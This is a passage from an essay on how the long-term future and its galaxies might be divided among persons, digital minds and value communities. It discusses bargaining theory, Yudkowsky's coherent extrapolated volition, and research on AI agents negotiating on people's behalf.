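"One person, one share" requires a count of persons, which raises difficulties even for today's population. About a quarter of the people alive are under 15. If they had no claims, countries with young populations would lose the most. If they had full claims, somebody would have to manage about five billion galaxies for them, and if parents did so, those with large families would control more than other adults. Barring trustees from selling or mortgaging a child's claim before the child grew up would remove the worst temptation.

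A baby born the day after the count would get nothing except what its family chose to give it. Counting everyone who will ever live wouldn't solve this, because if there were 10^52 future people, the eight billion alive now would together have less than one part in 10^42 of the claims. Future people also can't consent, so they can be beneficiaries but not parties. Keeping some resources for later rounds would help them, but families would then have a reason to have more children before each round, so the number of people born would depend partly on the rule.

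Minds that run on computers would make the count far easier to manipulate, because people could mass-produce them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that such minds might have claims of their own, and that some might get far more out of a given quantity of resources than any human could. They warn that ignoring these minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively respecting their interests could be disastrous for humanity.

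Suppose a digital person counts as one of the eight billion and can make a copy of itself in a day, and every copy can do the same. After 33 days there are about 8.6 billion of them. If each counts as a person, together they are entitled to 52 per cent of the galaxies, and every human's share has fallen by about half. This is cloning in the sense defined earlier, but it is harder to object to than a company splitting in two to gain a seat. The company's split creates no new person, whereas each of these copies might be able to think and suffer, and none of them chose to be made.

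One proposal is to count all copies of a person as the same person, so that nobody could gain resources by copying themselves. The 8.6 billion copies would then share 2.5 galaxies, or about 30 stars each, so they would not be poor.

Copies would not stay the same, however. Two that spent a century apart, with different friends and different work, would seem to be two people by any ordinary standard. If the law recognised them as separate after a century, anyone could gain extra shares by making copies and waiting, but if it never did, a person could live for a million years without a claim of their own because of something that happened before they existed. The law would also need a test for what counts as a copy. Someone could change a copy's memories a few at a time until it just passed as a new person. They could also build a mind from scratch that had none of their memories but wanted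 everything they wanted. That mind would not be a copy, but it would use its share just as they would.

A sturdier rule would require whoever creates a new mind to give it part of their own share. Nobody would then gain by copying themselves, whether or not the copies later diverged, and nobody would have to measure how similar two minds were. If the rule also covered children, an only child would inherit more than a child with nine siblings. Shares would be equal only among the people on the original list, and their descendants' shares would depend on that list and on what their families left them. The date of the list would matter a great deal, because anyone who could make copies before then would still profit from them.

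Companies would have the most to gain from a late date. If digital minds counted as persons, a company could create a billion of them before then and train them to want what its owners want. A ban on forced alignment might rule out the crudest cases, but the line is hard to draw. Parents also raise children to share their beliefs, and few people think those children should lose their claims.

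## Value communities as parties

If value communities were the parties and had equal weights, a company would gain nothing by creating a billion minds that shared its owners' aims, because those minds would join a community that already had a seat. The owners could still gain by giving half of the minds a slightly different doctrine and applying for a second seat.

The main argument for value communities is that an agreement about the future is an agreement about how people will use resources. Someone who wants forests to survive gains from every preserved forest, whoever owns the land. People who share that aim gain or lose together, and if they bargain as a group, they can pay for the moral public goods that separate owners would neglect.

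Two self-interested people who each want to live for a million years have similar wishes, but neither gains when the other's wish comes true. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes value systems as traders in a market for the future. Each egoist is a separate trader, while all the utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible whoever enjoys it, form one very large trader. Giving every trader equal weight would penalise people for sharing values. If sixty of a hundred people were egoists and the other forty shared a cause, there would be 61 parties, and the cause would get 1.6 per cent of the resource.

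### Trade between people with different ends

Tomasik imagines a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If each has an even chance of winning, the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

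The ecologists and the welfarists could both do better by agreeing. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the number of insects. If so, the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. If each side considered this compromise about 60 per cent as good as total victory, each would get 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

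To find the Nash solution, Tomasik assumes that when the welfarists' utility is A, the ecologists can get at most 100 − A²/100. The ecologists therefore give up more for each additional point the welfarists gain. Raising the welfarists' utility from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' maximum by 1 point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers that maximum by 19.

| Ecologists' and welfarists' chances | Value of the race to each | Nash solution | Gains |
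|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50 and 50 | 63 and 61 | 13 and 11 |
| 80–20 | 80 and 20 | 88 and 34 | 8 and 14 |

Both sides have the same bargaining weight throughout, so power matters only through the disagreement point. When the odds are 80–20 in the ecologists' favour, the welfarists gain more points than the ecologists, because the ecologists can still make concessions that lose them little. But each side's points measure only its own satisfaction, and the welfarists still end up with little more than half of what they would have got at even odds.

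How much the two sides can gain from a deal depends on how compatible their goals are. In another of Tomasik's examples, one group wants as many paperclips as possible and a group half as powerful wants as many staples as possible. If both are indifferent to risk, they gain nothing from a deal, because a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth the same as a two-thirds chance of getting them all. But suppose someone designs a staple that can hold paperclips, so that resources used for staples also produce half as many paperclips as they would if used only for paperclips. The Nash solution then gives the staple group half of the resources instead of a third, and the paperclip group gets three-quarters of the maximum number of paperclips instead of two-thirds.

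Forethought expects opportunities like this between people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, since they could create a society that was both blissful and wise. Communities may also want different places or resources. In the earlier example of a utopia in the Milky Way, both communities get nearly everything they want because one cares little about other galaxies. Some groups may want rocky planets to live on, and others may want only energy.

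The gains from a deal could be small if both communities want as much as possible of something very specific. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Neither sees any value in the other's worship, so each could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

Some people might refuse to trade. If someone thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable, a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe is worth twice as much to them as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such views are rare. A more common obstacle is that people often become less willing to compromise on something sacred when they are offered money for it. They are more open to compromise when the other side offers to concede something it holds sacred.

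### Models from moral uncertainty

Philosophers have developed rules for bargaining between moral views while studying what one person should do when unsure which moral theory is right. The person's credence in a theory is how likely they think it is to be true.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that a morally uncertain person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting a lottery to decide the result, with an option that gets 30 per cent of the votes having a 30 per cent chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to small parties.

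In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty believe that eating pork is always wrong. Although linguine is acceptable to fifty delegates and curry to only thirty, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on curry because nobody strongly objects to it.

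*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses the weighted Nash solution, with credences as the bargaining weights. Suppose two theories each rate their own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If each theory's fallback is 0, the Nash solution is the compromise whenever the person's credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent.

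Lloyd proposes a third model in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Each theory's representative gets a share of the person's money and time, which the representatives can then trade. A donor who has 60 per cent credence that global health matters most, and 40 per cent that future generations do, would split her donations 60–40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

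The Nash solution can give a different split. If the representative for global health dislikes risk (with utility equal to the square root of its share) and the fallback is a 60–40 lottery for the whole budget, health gets only about half the money. Lloyd sees no good reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

Trades between the representatives also matter. Suppose a woman is choosing both a career and where to donate. On one theory, the world most needs her research on climate change, and on the other, it most needs her money for global health. The two theories' representatives could agree that she will spend more of her time on the research and give all her spare money to global health.

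Lloyd sets the terms of such trades with a rule that needs only rankings, because some moral theories don't fit the utilities that Nash's method requires. Each side lists the deal it likes best, then adds its next-best deals at the same pace as the other sides until one deal appears on every list.

Lloyd's approach resembles a practical scheme for dividing the future, in which each community would receive resources in proportion to its size and then trade. One of his examples shows why giving each community its own resources might not be enough. Two theories can each buy 50 units of goods. One values each unit of X at 10 and each unit of Z at −10, the other has the opposite values, and both value each unit of Y at 9. If each buys its favourite, the total value is zero for both. If they contract to buy only Y, it is 900 for both. Two communities that each filled half the universe with what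 the other found horrifying would likewise cancel out each other's gains.

These models weight theories by one person's credence, whereas a division of the future would weight communities by their numbers or power. These weights can differ widely, since someone may be nearly certain of a view that few people hold. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining between theories metaphorical and say that there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement, so the philosopher has to choose a disagreement point. Real communities, by contrast, can refuse an agreement, and their refusal might lead to war.

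Imaginary delegates are also easier to manage. Newberry and Ord suggest letting theirs believe that a lottery decides the outcome while actually choosing the option with the most votes, so that a fringe view never wins by luck. Real delegates would soon discover the deception. Lloyd thinks that a theory's contractual rights should shrink as the person loses confidence in it. A real community that had given up a planet in exchange for a galaxy would hardly accept losing the galaxy because some of its members had changed their values.

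### One value system or two

In the 1650s the Russian church told believers to cross themselves with three fingers instead of two, among other reforms. Many refused, and some later burned themselves to death rather than conform. An outsider might have put both sides in the same value community, although they saw themselves as separate.

Members of a value community don't mind which of them holds a share, so a reasonable test of whether two groups belong to the same community is how much each values resources in the other's hands. By this test, Annie and Bob would clearly count as two communities, however similar their doctrines look.

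The test is harder to apply to two sects that each value a galaxy run by the other at 99 per cent of one they run themselves. Suppose there is also a third community that shares nothing with them, that all parties have equal weights and that nobody gets anything without an agreement. Counting the sects as one party would then cut their joint share from two-thirds to a half, as in the joint-bargaining paradox. Under linear utility, the Nash solution gives two separate sects the same two-thirds whether they value each other's galaxies at 99 per cent or at nothing, so it can't be used to decide whether they are one party or two. Someone would have to choose the percentage above which two sects count as one party, and because a sixth of the whole resource would depend on that choice, the sects would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their differences.

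Many people also belong partly to several communities. Tomasik describes a person's values as a list of weights, such as 0.94 for happiness, 0.19 for knowledge and 0.28 for complexity. If everyone had these weights and had to join the community for their strongest value, nobody would bargain for knowledge, even though everyone cared about it. Adding up everyone's weights would avoid this, as Adrian Hutter suggested to Tomasik.

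The weights a person gives to different values don't by themselves determine how that person would want to divide resources. Someone who gives happiness a weight of 0.6 and wilderness 0.4, and values each additional galaxy as much as the last, would devote everything to happiness. With logarithmic utility, the same weights would lead to a 60–40 split. People could also misreport their values. Someone who expected others to devote resources to wilderness could register as caring only about happiness.

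Forethought expects very rich people to spend most of their wealth on whichever want is hardest to satisfy. If so, the same person might belong to a different value community after the intelligence explosion than before it, so timing matters too.

If every value community had equal weight, a man who wanted galaxies full of statues of himself, and was the only adherent of his view, would get as much as a religion with a billion followers. A minimum membership requirement would exclude him, but it might also exclude people who were right about something important. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that as few as one person in a million would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, or about 8,000 people at today's population.

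### Independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. The economist Nicolaus Tideman recalled in 1987 that when he was twelve and running for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman called a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a member of the group wins, or which outsider wins if none does. Ordinary voting fails this test because similar candidates split their supporters' votes. Under other rules, adding clones can help the group win. In the Borda count, for example, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points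 to 2. If B's supporters then nominate a copy of B whom everyone ranks just below the original, B wins with 7 points to A's 6.

Bargaining with equal weights rewards clones, as the Borda count does in this example. The corresponding requirement for dividing resources is that splitting a party into identical copies should not change anyone else's share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method meets this requirement because a theory's copies must divide its original credence between them, and two parties with half the weight each count for as much as one with the full weight, as with Kalai's copies.

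Headcounts work the same way as long as each person counts only once. They also resolve the case of the two sects. If all three communities have the same number of members, the outsiders get a third whether the sects count as one party or two, because a merged party would have twice the outsiders' weight.

As with states, dividing the future by headcount would reward value communities for recruiting members. Declaring a faith is easy, and in the 2001 census about 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi. Communities would again gain by recruiting a company's billion new minds.

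If utility is linear and there are no fallbacks, communities weighted by headcount also get exactly what their members would get if persons were the parties. Weighting by headcount therefore solves the cloning problem by removing most of what made value communities a distinct way to set shares. People could still organise by values afterwards to trade or to fund shared causes.

### Doctrines, interpreters and power

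A value community needs a representative who can sign an agreement on its behalf. The Catholic Church has the pope, and the Holy See already makes treaties with states. Utilitarians have no such office, and neither do the many people who mildly dislike cruelty to animals but have never joined a group. Organised communities would probably reach the negotiations first, with membership lists and written demands.

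If value communities were the parties, their official interpreters would gain the most. If the Catholic Church bargained on behalf of its roughly 1.4 billion members and shares were proportional to headcount, it would receive about 3.5 billion galaxies. Catholics who disagree with the pope about contraception might then have as little influence over those galaxies as a citizen has over a ruling family's treasury.

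Interpreters can also change a doctrine under pressure. Forethought describes how the American government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to end polygamy, which the church had defended for decades as a religious practice. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that prohibited new plural marriages, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy. A government that couldn't get the terms it wanted from a value community might likewise pressure whoever spoke for it.

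Weighting communities by power would favour views with rich or well-armed supporters. Like weighting companies by market value, it would also reduce the incentive to split. Tomasik finds power-weighting unattractive but thinks it is unavoidable, because a side that could win a fight won't accept less than it would expect to gain by fighting.

A small movement might therefore prefer to wait until it has grown. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to spread and wouldn't settle early for small concessions, but he compares the choice to that of start-up founders deciding whether to sell, who can lose by holding out. For example, Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

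### Values whose objects cannot bargain

Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came from groups of people who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves, which chickens can't do. Future companies might also design digital minds that never complain about how people treat them.

If value communities are the parties, people who care about animals can make deals that benefit animals. Such deals may achieve a lot where others have no strong preference. Tomasik imagines a robotics company whose most effective training method makes its robots suffer. People who want to prevent this could offer the company some of their stars to use a slightly more expensive method, just as opponents of pollution could pay a factory to install filters.

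How well the animals do would still depend on the number or power of the people who care about them, and on what those people think is good for animals. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists could both claim to speak for a gazelle, which can't choose between them. The deep ecologists would preserve the lions that hunt it, while the welfarists might replace both species with robots.

Caring about others also makes people vulnerable to threats. Suppose that without a deal, Alice and Bob would each control half of a resource, worth 50 points to each of them, and that Bob also cares about animals. Alice threatens to treat animals cruelly if there is no deal, which would leave her own fallback at 50 points but lower Bob's to 10. If they agree to share 100 points with no cruelty, the Nash solution gives Alice 70 and Bob 30. Bob could have had 50 if Alice had been unable to make the threat.

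Forethought warns that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make such threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who do. If suffering is much worse than happiness is good, carrying out even a few threats could outweigh most of the value in the universe. A rule against threats would help, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last.

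### Coherent extrapolated volition

One might look for shared values without listing any communities. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI start from individuals and act on the wishes they would share after much more thought.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is box A but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wished to be and had grown up further together with everyone else. It would then act where these idealised wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines the result as what most existing humans, idealised in this way, would predictably want.

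The strength of people's wishes would count as well as their number. A firm wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. The AI would act for everyone alive but wouldn't need anyone's consent, so people would be principals rather than parties. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which could replace itself with a legislature or anything else that people turned out to want.

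He gives two main reasons for including everyone. The programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and an AI that served only some people would give the others a reason to fight over who built it.

He supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist building the same AI. The atheist would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so the best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, and the programmers realise they should take the same advice. This argument should persuade people who don't know who will build the AI first or who doubt their own values, but a team that was sure of both would have less reason to accept it.

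People's idealised wishes might not agree on enough. According to Forethought, even two people who both became utilitarians after long reflection might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, nothing would push them towards the same answer. Yudkowsky would have the AI keep options open where people's wishes diverged, so it might protect humanity from extinction but leave most of the galaxies for people to divide in some other way.

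A more serious objection is that a majority could turn against everyone else. Yudkowsky accepts that if the idealised wishes of 80 per cent of people formed one bloc, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He rejects a built-in bill of rights as a safeguard because the programmers would then be deciding for all of humanity, and he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He suggests instead that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome, with the power to stop the AI but not to change its plans. In a Nash bargain, the 20 per cent could protect themselves by refusing to sign and taking their fallback, but under Yudkowsky's proposal they would have no veto.

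## AI delegates for every person

Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people want and act on it without asking them. People could instead bargain through AI delegates, one for each person.

The argument for AI delegates is that people bargain through governments, companies and churches because bargaining one by one takes too much time and effort, and delegates would remove most of that burden. Bargaining through groups also distorts the shares, as it did for the hundred people in the earlier example. So once people can manage without groups, each person should take part directly.

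Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other side, agreeing terms and enforcing a deal. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately, with no need for regulation. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make them that low. In one of his examples, the AI delegate of a family whose child has asthma charges diesel trucks a fee to use the street, and each truck's delegate either pays or takes another route. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also hopes that AI agents will become people's "faithful representatives" and negotiate for them with low transaction costs.

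Krier expects delegates to start with office thermostats and household chores, and perhaps one day to help with disputes between states. Dividing the long-term future would be a far bigger task than any of these.

### The cost of bargaining one by one

If n parties each had to deal separately with every other, they would need n(n−1)/2 channels, because each party has n−1 others to talk to and each channel serves two parties. Two hundred states would need 19,900 channels, which diplomats could just about manage. Eight billion people would need about 32 billion billion. If each person's delegate spent one second with every other delegate, one at a time, it would take about 250 years to meet them all.

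*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents can carry on many negotiations at once, because they use computing power rather than people's time. A delegate holding a thousand conversations at a time would finish the round in about three months. The round still wouldn't divide the future, because two delegates can settle only what concerns the two of them, and everybody has to accept the same division.

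Delegates can report to a central body instead of negotiating with each other in pairs. Each delegate sends the body one report of its principal's preferences, and the body applies an announced rule, such as the Nash bargaining solution, and sends back the result. Eight billion people need eight billion reports. Doubling the population doubles the number of reports, whereas it would roughly quadruple the number of channels needed for every pair of delegates to negotiate directly.

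The central body would have to check that every delegate belonged to a different living person. Shahidi and colleagues warn that fake identities become harder to detect when agents make the deals, and they mention a system that scans people's irises to confirm that each person is unique. Without such a check, one person could multiply their representation by entering a thousand delegates.

Under the linear assumptions used earlier, with no fallbacks, the central body would have almost nothing to compute, since everyone would get the same share. Delegates become useful when people want different things. One person may want a galaxy close to home, while another would rather have several remote ones. Economists have long had good ways to match people with what they want. One is deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962. It produces matches in which no two participants would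 both prefer each other to the partners they have, and it gives the side that makes the proposals no reason to lie about its preferences. Few markets use it, because it requires people to rank all their options. A delegate that knew its principal's tastes could rank 20 billion galaxies, which nobody could do by hand.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, regard a negotiation among everyone affected as the ideal, but think it would usually take too many resources even for advanced AI. They would have an AI system choose whichever method gives the largest expected product of people's gains, after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. The system might follow a simple rule for a routine decision, but simulate the bargain that people would have reached when the decision is important. By this standard, a permanent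 division of nearly everything would justify a very resource-intensive method. But the system would run a simulation without asking anyone for consent, so people would again be principals and not parties.

Groups do not always distort shares. As the earlier example showed, weighting states by population removes the distortion if each state divides its share in proportion to its residents. This would be much simpler than building eight billion delegates. Delegates would improve on it only if people had reason to distrust whoever divided their state's share.

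### How a delegate works

HABERMOLT is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). Its design is a fair guide to what an AI delegate would have to do when the future is divided.

The agent first interviews its user and saves what it learns in a lasting memory, which it brings to every later debate. Shahidi and colleagues say these interviews can go wrong because people can't fully say what they want and because agents misunderstand what people do say. They expect fewer problems when preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. A person deciding what to do with two and a half galaxies is more like the buyer, and also has no experience with anything similar.

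When a new question comes up, the agent has to predict its user's view. Low and colleagues cite a demanding standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which a digital representative should lead the group to the same outcome as if the person had taken part. There is little evidence on how close current systems come to this. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer talked to 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about hiring local or foreign workers. A model then predicted their positions from the transcripts with 82 per cent accuracy. But the interviews had covered the same two topics, so this was an easier test than predicting someone's view on a subject they had never discussed.

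Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model the errors mathematically. If a person's true position is θ and the AI model's default assumption about people in general is μ, the delegate's expected position is

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose someone wants to leave 80 per cent of all galaxies wild, the model's default is 50 per cent, and λ is 0.6. The delegate will then argue for 68 per cent. A person who wanted 100 per cent would get a delegate that argued for 80, so people with unusual views lose the most. If the group's decision is the average of the delegates' positions, errors cancel when people disagree in opposite directions. One person at 80 and another at 20 still average 50. When everyone is at 80, the group ends up at 68.

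Telling a delegate more about one's preferences takes effort, and Chen and colleagues found that people with opposing views make more of that effort, since each wants to stop the other from moving the decision further from what they prefer. People who agree tend to leave the explaining to others. Supporters of a shared cause might therefore understate their support for it, much as they would underfund it. In the model, delegates never represent the group's preferences better overall than direct participation would, but they can still be worth using if taking part in person is a heavy burden.

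On HABERMOLT, an agent can also write a candidate statement for the whole group to adopt if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent then ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method, which compares them in pairs, picks a winner. A statement that beats every other one head to head always wins. The method is also independent of clones, so an agent can't help its side by submitting several copies of the same statement.

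Finally, users get a weekly email about something their agent did that another AI system flagged as possibly misrepresenting them, and they can edit or withdraw what the agent wrote. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. A website can reasonably take silence as approval, but a treaty that bound someone's descendants for millions of years would need that person's explicit approval.

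### Bargaining results

The best evidence on whether delegates help groups bargain comes from *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of optional AI help. An advisor recommended moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it.

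When asked which they would use again, 44 per cent of players chose the advisor and only 19 per cent the delegate. Yet only the delegate seemed to help. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved about 54 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the advisor and the coach made almost no difference.

Zhu and colleagues describe the delegate's effect as significant, but it is significant only before they correct for having tested three kinds of help. The correction raises the probability that chance alone would produce a gain that large from about 3 per cent to 10 per cent, above the usual limit of 5 per cent.

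Their explanation is that people made the AI's suggestions worse. Players with an advisor changed 29 per cent of the offers they had asked it for, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and on many turns they didn't ask at all. On their own, people tended to prefer cautious, even swaps. These earned fewer points here, but they aren't necessarily a mistake among people who have to deal with one another again. Time pressure may also have mattered, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than ten of them to respond. That left players with an advisor less time to think but didn't affect the delegate.

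Consulting the principal can also improve results. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between pairs of AI agents across seven games and eight models. In some, one agent could consult a user, played by another AI model, and needed that user's consent to a deal. In others, the agent had only written instructions. Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain was 7 per cent if the user spoke only at the start, and there was no gain if the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

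Having a user helped the agents most when they haggled over a single price or split $100, where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. It made no significant difference in the two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. If everyone had a delegate that consulted them, much of the advantage would therefore probably cancel out.

### Lost differences and unequal treatment

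A delegate may bargain well and still fail to convey what is distinctive about the person it represents. On HABERMOLT, opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for the first group and 0.649 for the second, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the users who completed those interviews may have had stronger views. Longer user profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive, so giving a delegate more information may not be enough.

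The consensus statements were also bland. Low and colleagues had two AI judges rate how easily a policymaker could act on statements from ten debates. The agents' winning statements scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, while statements by a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The specific statements were less representative, but the judges disagreed greatly about how much. One judge thought the specific version represented 26 per cent of the agents better than a baseline statement did; the other thought 87 per cent. Eight billion delegates could easily agree that space should benefit everyone without deciding how many galaxies each person gets.

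Other people may also treat a person worse for using a delegate. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds they divided 12 points, and any two players could close a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less. Others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them.

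The gap persisted in deals that all three players accepted, so giving everyone a veto might not close it. It was also about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human as when they described it as independent, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Early users of delegates might therefore get worse deals. If everyone had a delegate, bargainers would have no human opponents to favour, and groups in which every player was labelled "AI" earned only about 5 per cent less than groups in which every player was labelled "Human".

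### From coloured chips to galaxies

In the chip game, the researchers told players what each colour was worth to them. In the negotiations between pairs of agents, they gave the values either to the agent or to a simulated user whom the agent could ask. Some agents therefore had to find out what their user wanted, but the user already had a precise answer. Few people would know so precisely what a galaxy was worth to them. The experiments also involved only two or three players and small sums of money or none. A bad division of the universe might last for billions of years, far longer than the few minutes that a bad trade lasted in the chip game.

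The AI models in these experiments were far weaker than any that would negotiate over galaxies. Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose partly for its speed. Better models will probably bargain better and may predict people's views more accurately, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well future delegates would perform. They are more informative about people. Players wanted to keep control, users rarely checked what their agents had done, and bargainers offered less to opponents they took for AI. These habits might persist as the technology improves, though they could change as people get used to it.

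When the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible signed up, which suggests that few people would take part without help. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI delegate that estimates the probability that the investor would support each proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the amount each person had invested.

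Fulay and colleagues suggest testing this but report no trial of it. They worry that delegates would represent some groups less accurately than others and that investors might stop paying attention. But most small investors already pay no attention, so even an imperfect delegate could give them more influence than they have now. It could likewise give most people more influence over space treaties.

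### Billions of vetoes

Making bargaining easier doesn't make people agree. If eight billion people decided independently, each person's chance of refusing would have to be at most about one in 11.5 billion for there to be at least an even chance of unanimity. Delegates could also misread their principals. If one in a million rejected a deal that its principal would have accepted, 8,000 delegates would block the agreement.

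Some people would refuse an acceptable offer in order to get more. Suppose a developer would pay ten homeowners up to $100,000 in total, and each owner would accept $5,000. If each owner's delegate asks for $15,000, the deal fails, although everyone could have gained from it. Faster negotiation doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows what the others would accept.

Krier suggests that the owners pool their delegates. Each owner privately states a minimum, and everyone gets the same price if the deal goes ahead. If the developer has fixed that price in advance at, say, $10,000 each, overstating the minimum risks losing the deal and can't raise the payment. But an owner whose true minimum is $11,000 can still stop the project. Krier would make persistent hold-outs pay a tax on the price they name, or reimburse others for what the refusal costs them. Nobody could afford to reimburse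 eight billion people for the loss of the universe, so applying the reimbursement rule to the division of the long-term future would in practice abolish the veto.

A better reply is to keep equal claims and drop the individual veto, as most proposals for persons as parties do. Each person could then refuse any trade involving their own claim without stopping anyone else's trades. Delegates would suit this well because it requires billions of small voluntary trades. But somebody would have to assign the claims first, and Krier concedes that who starts with which rights is a collective choice that delegates can't make for people. The transaction-cost argument is therefore much stronger for trading shares after a division than for deciding what the shares should be.

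### Unequal delegates

Rich people could buy better delegates. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees after interviewing each of them for less than ten minutes. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. In parallel runs of the market, the company secretly gave some employees a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12.

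The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had both models, in different runs, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so people couldn't make up for a weaker agent by giving it tougher instructions.

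Other comparisons point the same way, though the size of the gap varies. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more. Even 2 per cent of two and a half galaxies is about five billion stars. In simulated supply-chain deals, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that 22.4 per cent of the agreements reached by the weakest models lost money for one of the parties. The figure was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the best.

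Krier would have governments or charities give people vouchers to buy a delegate, or provide everyone with a basic one, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy, certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. That might work for selling bicycles, but it can't for a single agreement that covers everybody.

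The supply-chain results give some support to a basic service, since even middling models avoided nearly all the loss-making deals. Fixing the shares in advance would also help, because delegates would then have less to win from one another. Negotiations are already unequal without AI delegates, since rich countries send larger and better-prepared delegations than poor ones, and most people have no representative of their own.

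### The companies that supply them

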